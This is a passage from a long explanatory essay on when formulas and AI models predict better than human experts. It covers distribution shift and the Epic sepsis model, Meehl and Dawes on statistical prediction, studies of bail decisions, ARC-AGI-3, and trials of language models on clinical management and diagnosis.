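
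More records of the same kind would not have helped, because hospitals would have kept treating asthmatics aggressively. The hospital needed to know who would die without that care, but the records showed only who died given the care they received. An experiment that withheld care from randomly chosen asthmatics would answer the question, but no hospital could ethically run it.

### How a good test gets worse in a new hospital

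A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to build a system and the cases it handles in use. Even a simple change in how common a disease is can make a large difference.

Suppose a test has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it gives a positive result for 80% of patients with the disease, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it gives a negative result for 90% of those without it. Its developers try it in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, then sell it to one where 2% do.

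| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

In general, if *q* is the proportion of patients who are ill, the share of correct alarms is

(sensitivity × *q*) / [sensitivity × *q* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *q*)].

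The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, so anyone who knows the local rate of illness can calculate how likely an alarm is to be right. An alarm that is right 14% of the time may still justify treatment, because the threshold from the first section is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. But staff will have to handle about six false alarms for every real one.

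The problem is worse if the link between the signs and the disease changes. If the second hospital also treats many cancer patients, whose drugs disturb the same blood counts, specificity might drop to 80%. False alarms would then double to 196, and only 16 of 212 alarms, or 7.5%, would be correct. The hospital could not have predicted this from its rate of illness and would have to try the test on its own patients.

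### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis. The model used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

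*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the alert level the hospital used, with 12% of alerts correct. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

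Distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap. The hospital, years and patients were different, but so was the definition of sepsis used to label cases. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition.

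A comparison of hospitals gives cleaner evidence of shift. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the same sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Higher prevalence alone should raise the share of alarms that are correct, so sepsis was presumably harder to distinguish from these patients' other illnesses.

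The model also seems to have relied on a shortcut cue. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, a later Michigan study found that it correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure was 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A warning is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered that test. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

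Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis in place of billing codes, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

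This is a real improvement, though the study doesn't show how much of it came from the new definition, the local tuning or the different statistical method. The study also leaves out sepsis that doctors never recognised, because the definition only includes cases where they ordered cultures and antibiotics.

The four systems still differed. Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37, so a single national setting would have served at least one of them badly. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, at 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, which had an AUC of 0.85. The main reason is that sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients tested in Oregon, the effect shown in the table above. In August 2025, more than 100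 organisations were still using the first version.

### How much of this applies to language models?

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) concluded from failures like these that learned systems detect patterns but cannot use context to fill in what is missing, as a driver does when snow covers half a lane marking. In one example, a driverless shuttle crashed because it could not tell that the lorry in front was slowly reversing and that the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too. Cummings doubted that engineers could keep collecting examples for every such gap, and thought that learned systems would remain unable to make alternative plans in ambiguous situations for the foreseeable future.

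Language models train on text about almost everything people write about, so fewer cases are entirely new to them than to these older systems. That text includes medical books that describe asthma as dangerous, even if one set of hospital records suggests otherwise. Many models also reason through a problem before answering, so they can work out a new case instead of only comparing it with old ones.

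*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, reports that training on large amounts of text has generally made systems more robust to distribution shift, but very long documents and conversations with many turns still cause difficulty.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied what happens when a model's users change. They sorted real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 by date, place and type of user. They trained small models on one group's requests and tested them on another group's, alongside models trained on that second group. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer. The models trained on the first group lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different types of user.

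The 73% is the share of comparisons the model lost, not a drop in accuracy, and many of its answers may have been only slightly worse. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they learned to follow instructions from a few thousand examples of one group's requests. The result is a good reason to be cautious about a small model that a company has tuned for its own customers, but it is weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

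*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that programs for detecting AI-written text did much worse on kinds of text missing from their training data. Combining several datasets for training narrowed the gap but did not close it, so more data does not always solve the problem.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The most direct test of whether AI can handle the unfamiliar is a set of simple video games called ARC-AGI-3. Its designers made each game unlike existing games and the others in the set (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). A player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys to press and can sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

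The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a fairly good human player on a first attempt:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all.

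In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models. A *harness* is software that helps a model with tasks such as keeping track of its earlier moves. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation decided to leave harnesses out of its official scores because the results might reflect the skill of the people who built the harnesses.

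By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A system could score 70% by finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline.

Scores rose similarly on the previous test in the series, which uses static puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. This rise is weaker evidence, because the foundation suspects that newer models have trained on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours although its instructions never mentioned the code. A developer could also train a model on imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the foundation keeps its test games private and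 deliberately made them different from the published ones.

The standard score is enough to refute the unqualified claim that a system trained on the past cannot cope with a situation it has never met. Moxie's version, that AI cannot predict or speculate about things it has no data on, no longer holds as a general rule. Cummings's description of learned systems was fair for the computer vision of 2021, but the best models can now explore an unfamiliar setting, form a theory of how it works and change their plans.

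### What the games leave out

In ARC-AGI-3, players can find everything they need by looking at the screen or pressing keys, but many real decisions depend on facts that nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes that show up in a text from changes in things the text omits. Standard corrections deal only with the first kind. The paper's own method estimates how far a model's performance might fall, but does not recover the missing facts. If a pneumonia patient's record does not mention intensive care, better reasoning about the record will not reveal whether the patient received it. A person reading the same record would have the same problem, but could ask a nurse. An AI agent could also ask if it noticed the gap and had permission.

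Models can also lack local context. A model could not have learned from a general medical text that an alert score of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a score of 37 at Emory. Staff learn this kind of thing over years in one place, and a language model has to get it from local records or from the people who work there. This limit is partly practical, and it should shrink as hospitals and companies connect models to more of their own data.

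Giving a system an aim that nobody has stated is harder. Each game has a hidden but fixed goal, and it signals when the player has reached it. A hospital that wants to "help the patients who need it most" may not have decided what that means, and it can't test different meanings on its patients and restart after each one. A more capable system trained on cost would only have been better at identifying the patients with the highest costs.

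There are early signs that a system can be good at games without being good at working out what people want. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' impressions, and the same article includes evidence against it. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the model 37.6% on a measure of alignment (roughly, acting as its users would want), against 9.3% for the next-best model. It scored higher largely because it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data.

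## Have statistical formulas already beaten expert judgement?

A sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases might still be worth having if doctors on their own missed even more. Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI, and the results have mostly favoured the formulas. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which trained people and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the people.

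The two methods differ in how they combine the facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. The equation can still include human impressions, such as an interviewer's rating of a patient's mood from 1 to 5, which it would treat like any other number.

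*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and in most of the others the two were about equally accurate. According to a later preface to Meehl's book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. A 10% advantage is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to run, which favours using it even when it is only as accurate as an expert.

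### Formulas with crude weights

One might expect the formulas to owe their success to careful tuning. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that they needed very little. The formulas in question have the form

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ.

Each *z* is one fact about the case, measured in standard deviations (typical distances from the average) so that different kinds of fact share a scale. Each *w* is the weight given to that fact. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes tried equal weights and random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against an applicant, so that a higher test score always counted in the applicant's favour.

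Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher. A professor skimming files would have trouble making that trade-off the same way for every pair of applicants.

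The table shows how strongly different methods' predictions correlated with the real outcomes in four of the comparisons Dawes reports. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | People | Formula imitating those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
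| Illinois students' grades, by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon professors' later ratings of students, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the people in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them, and Dawes estimates that they need up to 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula before they reliably beat equal weights.

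The exact weights matter little because formulas give similar answers when each fact pushes their scores in the same direction. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and have equal variance, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.8, even though the first gives *Y* twice the weight of *X* and the second does the reverse.

None of these correlations is high. A dean who compared the admissions committee's 0.2 with a formula's 0.4 wrote, "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each accounts for, 4% and 16%. Dawes answered that nobody had shown that the other 84% could be predicted, since so much of a career depends on chance. That is a good defence of the formula against the committee, but a university that used the formula would still often have been wrong. The committee's figure is also uncertain, because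 it comes from only 23 students.

### Why experts lose to imitations of themselves

The table's second column of figures shows the strangest result. Researchers fitted a formula to each person's predictions without using the true outcomes, and the formula then predicted those outcomes better than the person had. This was true for every Illinois student who made predictions and for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists.

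The imitation contains no knowledge that the person lacked. It does apply the person's usual rule in the same way every time, whereas people give different answers to similar cases because they are tired, or have just seen an unusual case, or because some vivid detail catches their attention. If these variations have nothing to do with the outcome, then

correlation of judgements with outcome = correlation of the rule with outcome × √(share of the variation in judgements that comes from the rule).

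For example, if a rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome but half of the variation in a person's judgements is noise, the correlation for those judgements falls to 0.50 × 0.71 = 0.35. The Illinois students' rules had a correlation of 0.50, and their own judgements had one of 0.33.

People are much better at noticing facts than at combining them. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. Dawes therefore wanted experts to choose and measure the facts, and a formula to add them up.

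Dawes's claim covers comparisons in which the expert and the formula work from the same recorded facts. A doctor at the bedside may see things that never reach the record. In his notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, updated 2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi also finds the results hard to reconcile with other experiments, in which people use simple rules of thumb to make good judgements about problems like those they meet in daily life. The comparisons may have put experts in an unnatural position, but Shalizi leaves the question open.

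### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation based on age, academic field and personality gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include them, but any sensible person would lower the estimate because they know that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

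In practice, experts treat too many cases as exceptions to the formula. Almost every case has something unusual about it, but the unusual fact often matters less than it seems to. Shalizi notes that formulas have outperformed even experts who could see the formula's answer, apparently because the experts relied too much on their own judgement.

A few good corrections can be outweighed by many bad ones, as an invented example shows. A formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. An expert overrules it in 20 cases of the broken-leg kind, and the formula was wrong in 18 of them, so the total rises to 766. The expert then overrules it on a hunch in 200 more cases, and the formula was right in 130 of them. This adds 70 correct answers and loses 130, so the total falls to 706, which is worse than the formula alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a formula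 helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrules, which is hard to achieve when the formula is right three times out of four.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

In the Oregon admissions study, professors could rate only the students whom the university had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, and it affects many comparisons of people and machines. D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that it arises because the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

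In American bail decisions, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether released defendants come back for their hearings, but it never finds out whether jailed defendants would have. Jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record, because the judge may have jailed them for something that the record omits, such as a threat made in court.

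A 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges with a learned system that predicted which defendants would miss court or commit a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, explains that Kleinberg's team got around part of the problem because cases went to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others.

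In a simplified example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 fail to appear. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and use the model to pick the 100 riskiest for jail. They know how all 900 behaved because all of them were released. If 50 of those 100 failed to appear, then 130 of the remaining 800 did, so the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

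This method cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these people, the team tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could cut crime, which they mainly measured as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either way, racial disparities could also fall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest.

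The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and jail low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Dawes's imitations had when predicting students' grades.

Judges might have had other aims that the model ignored, such as keeping a parent with a job out of jail. Researchers call this the *omitted-payoff problem*. It is less severe here than in sentencing because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, while judges passing sentence also consider punishment and deterrence. The estimated gains also remained after checks on whether judges were favouring people who had jobs or were married.

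### Other courts, other formulas

Later studies make the result look less general. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what judges wanted and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with the model's where those errors occurred improved results, but replacing every decision made results better or worse depending on how much weight each kind of mistake is given.

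Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor points system that many American courts use. Its recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions, and following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it. Kleinberg's result therefore shows what a well-built model could do in New York, but does not guarantee that the formula a particular court has bought will do as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most tools courts use are still simple statistical ones and that the evidence for more advanced methods is mixed, perhaps because a criminal record contains only a few useful facts.

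A few judges can also spot important facts that an algorithm misses. In a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The judges who did worse also used information outside the algorithm, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

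The laboratory evidence is mixed too. Volunteers given a short list of facts sometimes predict reoffending as well as algorithms do. But they have usually received only relevant information, and in the experiment where they did best, they learned after each case whether they had been right. A judge has to pick the useful facts out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and a defendant's manner, and may never learn whether the prediction was right.

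### A few facts reproduce many bail decisions

People often defend human judges by saying that they treat each defendant as an individual. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they looked for *decision trees* that reached the same decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants.

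They first set aside the cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases. Trees with at most five questions in a row reproduced 75% to 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

These figures make the trees look better than they are. The researchers removed the hardest cases, which raised the score. Before that, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 60% for one magistrate to 99% for another. The magistrates also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always guessed "refuse" would have been right most of the time.

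Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but with another magistrate's decisions only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A defendant's freedom depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. The researchers did not track what defendants did after release, so the study cannot show which magistrates were right.

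The researchers also read the files for a sample of the cases that no decision tree could explain. Every one involved a mistake in the data, charges in another county that were missing from the data, or a detail the magistrate mentioned at the hearing. Some of these are real "broken-leg" cases, in which a person knows an important fact that the formula lacks. They are also a reason to keep someone available to correct wrong records, even if a formula handles most of the other cases well.

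### Language models against managers and investors

Dawes's formulas required a person to choose the facts and turn them into numbers, but a language model can work directly from a written description. Early results were poor. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month forecasting tournament with 843 participants, on subjects from US politics to the war in Ukraine. GPT-4's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human crowd.

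Two years later, newer models did much better on a different task. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know the results, so the models could not have memorised them. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, and all the forecasters worked from these summaries.

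Each language model compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more money. The researchers calculated a ranking from each model's 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, doing about three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while being filmed.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
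|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The lead over the managers' ranking is large, but the lead over the best investor is less certain. With only 30 projects, it falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (*p* = 0.063). Picking the best of about 20 models after seeing the results also overstates how well a company could have expected to do by choosing one in advance. Still, several models scored above 0.60, so the result does not depend on one lucky model. In a second test with 26 projects and no human forecasters, the models scored somewhat lower, but most of the top models from the first test again did well.

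Whether the models beat the managers depends on what the forecast is for. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and an investor cares far more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures correctly. The last column shows that the managers together did about as well as the leading models at finding the big successes, even though the managers' full ranking was close to random.

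Adding human forecasts did not help. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Averaging two forecasts helps when both are good and they make different mistakes, but a much weaker forecast mostly makes the result worse. The researchers averaged the rankings afterwards, so the result doesn't show how an investor would do after reading a model's reasoning and challenging it.

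Choosing the model also took some knowledge, because Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models here despite being among the leaders on most general tests. The investors were current business students or recent graduates who had worked in finance or consulting, so the result does not show how the most successful venture capitalists would have done.

### What a better forecast leaves open

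These studies are strong evidence against trusting unaided human prediction by default. Someone who wants a person to make the prediction should be able to say what information that person will have that the formula does not use.

In every study, though, someone had already decided what to predict, such as a grade, a diagnosis, a missed court date or a sum of money. Kleinberg's two estimates show that the same model could support a policy that reduces crime while keeping as many people in jail, or one that jails far fewer people without increasing crime. Making the model more accurate would not settle which policy New York should prefer. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending in decisions about bail, sentencing and probation, which are partly judgements about what is right.

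A prediction of risk also doesn't show what to do about it. Shalizi credits the legal scholar Sonja Starr with pointing out that predicting whether someone will reoffend is different from predicting how a particular sentence would change that. Similarly, the pneumonia records didn't show how asthmatics would have fared without intensive care. If a defendant is likely to miss court because of a night job or the lack of a car, a reminder or a lift might work better than jail, but a risk score alone wouldn't show that.

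Dawes describes a case of successfully separating facts from aims. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would stop an attacker more reliably. Civil-liberties and minority groups objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers gave three aims: stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. The researchers then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on all three.

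The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The resulting choice stopped attackers more effectively than the bullet then in use, and was less likely to cause serious injury than either that bullet or the one the police had asked for. The city council accepted it. Equal weights had worked again, partly because the old bullet was worse on every count. But for eight of the bullets, no alternative was both better at stopping attackers and less likely to cause serious injury. Choosing among those eight meant deciding how much extra risk of injury to accept for a better chance of stopping an attacker, which ballistics tests could not determine.

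## How well do today's models handle decisions with several defensible answers?

Doctors regularly face trade-offs like the one over Denver's bullets, and researchers have tested language models on some of them in detail. Researchers distinguish diagnosis, working out what is wrong with a patient, from *management reasoning*, deciding what to do next, such as choosing a test or treatment, or waiting. They have studied management reasoning much less than diagnosis, according to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 paper in Nature.

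A diagnosis usually has one right answer, but the best next step can depend on facts that have nothing to do with the disease. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the lung case in the first section. If a doctor happens to find a two-centimetre lump in a hospital patient's lung, the best next step may be an immediate biopsy, a scheduled one, a different kind of scan or only repeat scans, depending on the patient's circumstances and wishes.

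### Five cases, with and without a chatbot

Goh and colleagues tested 92 American doctors between November 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 46 to use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and the other 46 to use only those resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to five written cases based on real patients. The cases arrived in stages, and doctors could not change an earlier answer after seeing what happened next. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case five times.

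The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), describes how the team scored questions with no single correct answer. For each case, a panel of five generalists and specialists agreed on the reasonable steps and how many points each was worth. Graders then marked the answers without knowing which came from a doctor with GPT-4, a doctor without it, or GPT-4 alone. Because the panels tried to include every reasonable step, a score of 40% can't be read as a pass or a fail.

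Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, so adding a doctor made no measurable difference. GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors is less certain, because it is based on 25 answers and is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074).

Some of the doctors' gain came from writing longer answers. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every extra 100 characters, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Doctors using GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, but the extra time explained only about one point of the benefit.

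A bigger problem, which Goh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scoring didn't penalize wrong answers. A doctor could add a useless or dangerous test to a good list without losing points. The researchers checked separately for harm and found that the share of answers that could have caused severe harm was 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. GPT-4 seems to have helped doctors think of more good steps without making their plans noticeably safer or more dangerous.

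An earlier trial of diagnosis by some of the same researchers did not show even this modest benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### A newer model on the same five cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on the five management cases. Its median score was 89%. In the earlier trial, the medians were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it.

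The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 89% mainly measures how many items a system can list. One question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient had enough to eat. In another part of the study, o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The list included a bone-marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations, but graders still rated it helpful, the second-highest rating.

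This criticism is largely right about the scoring, but the scoring can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 was scored the same way and could also have listed everything, yet it scored 42%. But o1-preview may have written much longer answers, and different physicians graded them. The doctors' scores also came from the earlier trial, so doctors and the new model weren't tested side by side. Better reasoning probably accounts for some of the jump from 42% to 89%, but these figures don't show how much.

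The model's advantage was less clear on other tasks. From the first information about a patient, o1-preview typically named 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using their usual resources, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). A gap of more than 20 points is better described as a large advantage that six cases were too few to confirm, although allenlimd counts it as a small or absent one.

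### Real patients in an emergency department

The study's test on emergency patients is more convincing, because the model and the doctors worked on the same cases and the graders did not know whose answers they were reading. The researchers used the unedited records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two senior doctors and o1, the full version of o1-preview, listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using only what the record contained by then. Two other doctors rated the lists. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

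The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | On arrival | After seeing the emergency doctor | On admission to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First doctor | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second doctor | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

On arrival, when staff knew least, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better doctor about 42. By admission, o1's lead had shrunk to two patients, which could easily be chance. Both the model and the doctors did worse with less information, but the doctors lost more accuracy, which is evidence against the claim that missing facts are a special weakness of AI.

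However, listing possible diagnoses is different from making a decision. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and they call their test a proof of concept. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, makes a similar objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. According to a press release, the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but it had only offered a second opinion on the diagnosis. The two doctors also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see and hear how distressed a patient is.

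The study covers only internal and emergency medicine, and its models are now old. OpenAI had replaced o1 with o3 before the paper appeared in April 2026, and several more generations followed by the end of that year. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

### Twenty-one models that failed at listing diagnoses

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported a much less encouraging result the same month in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models first received basic facts and had to give a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. In later stages, they received examination and test results and answered questions about further tests, the final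 diagnosis and treatment.

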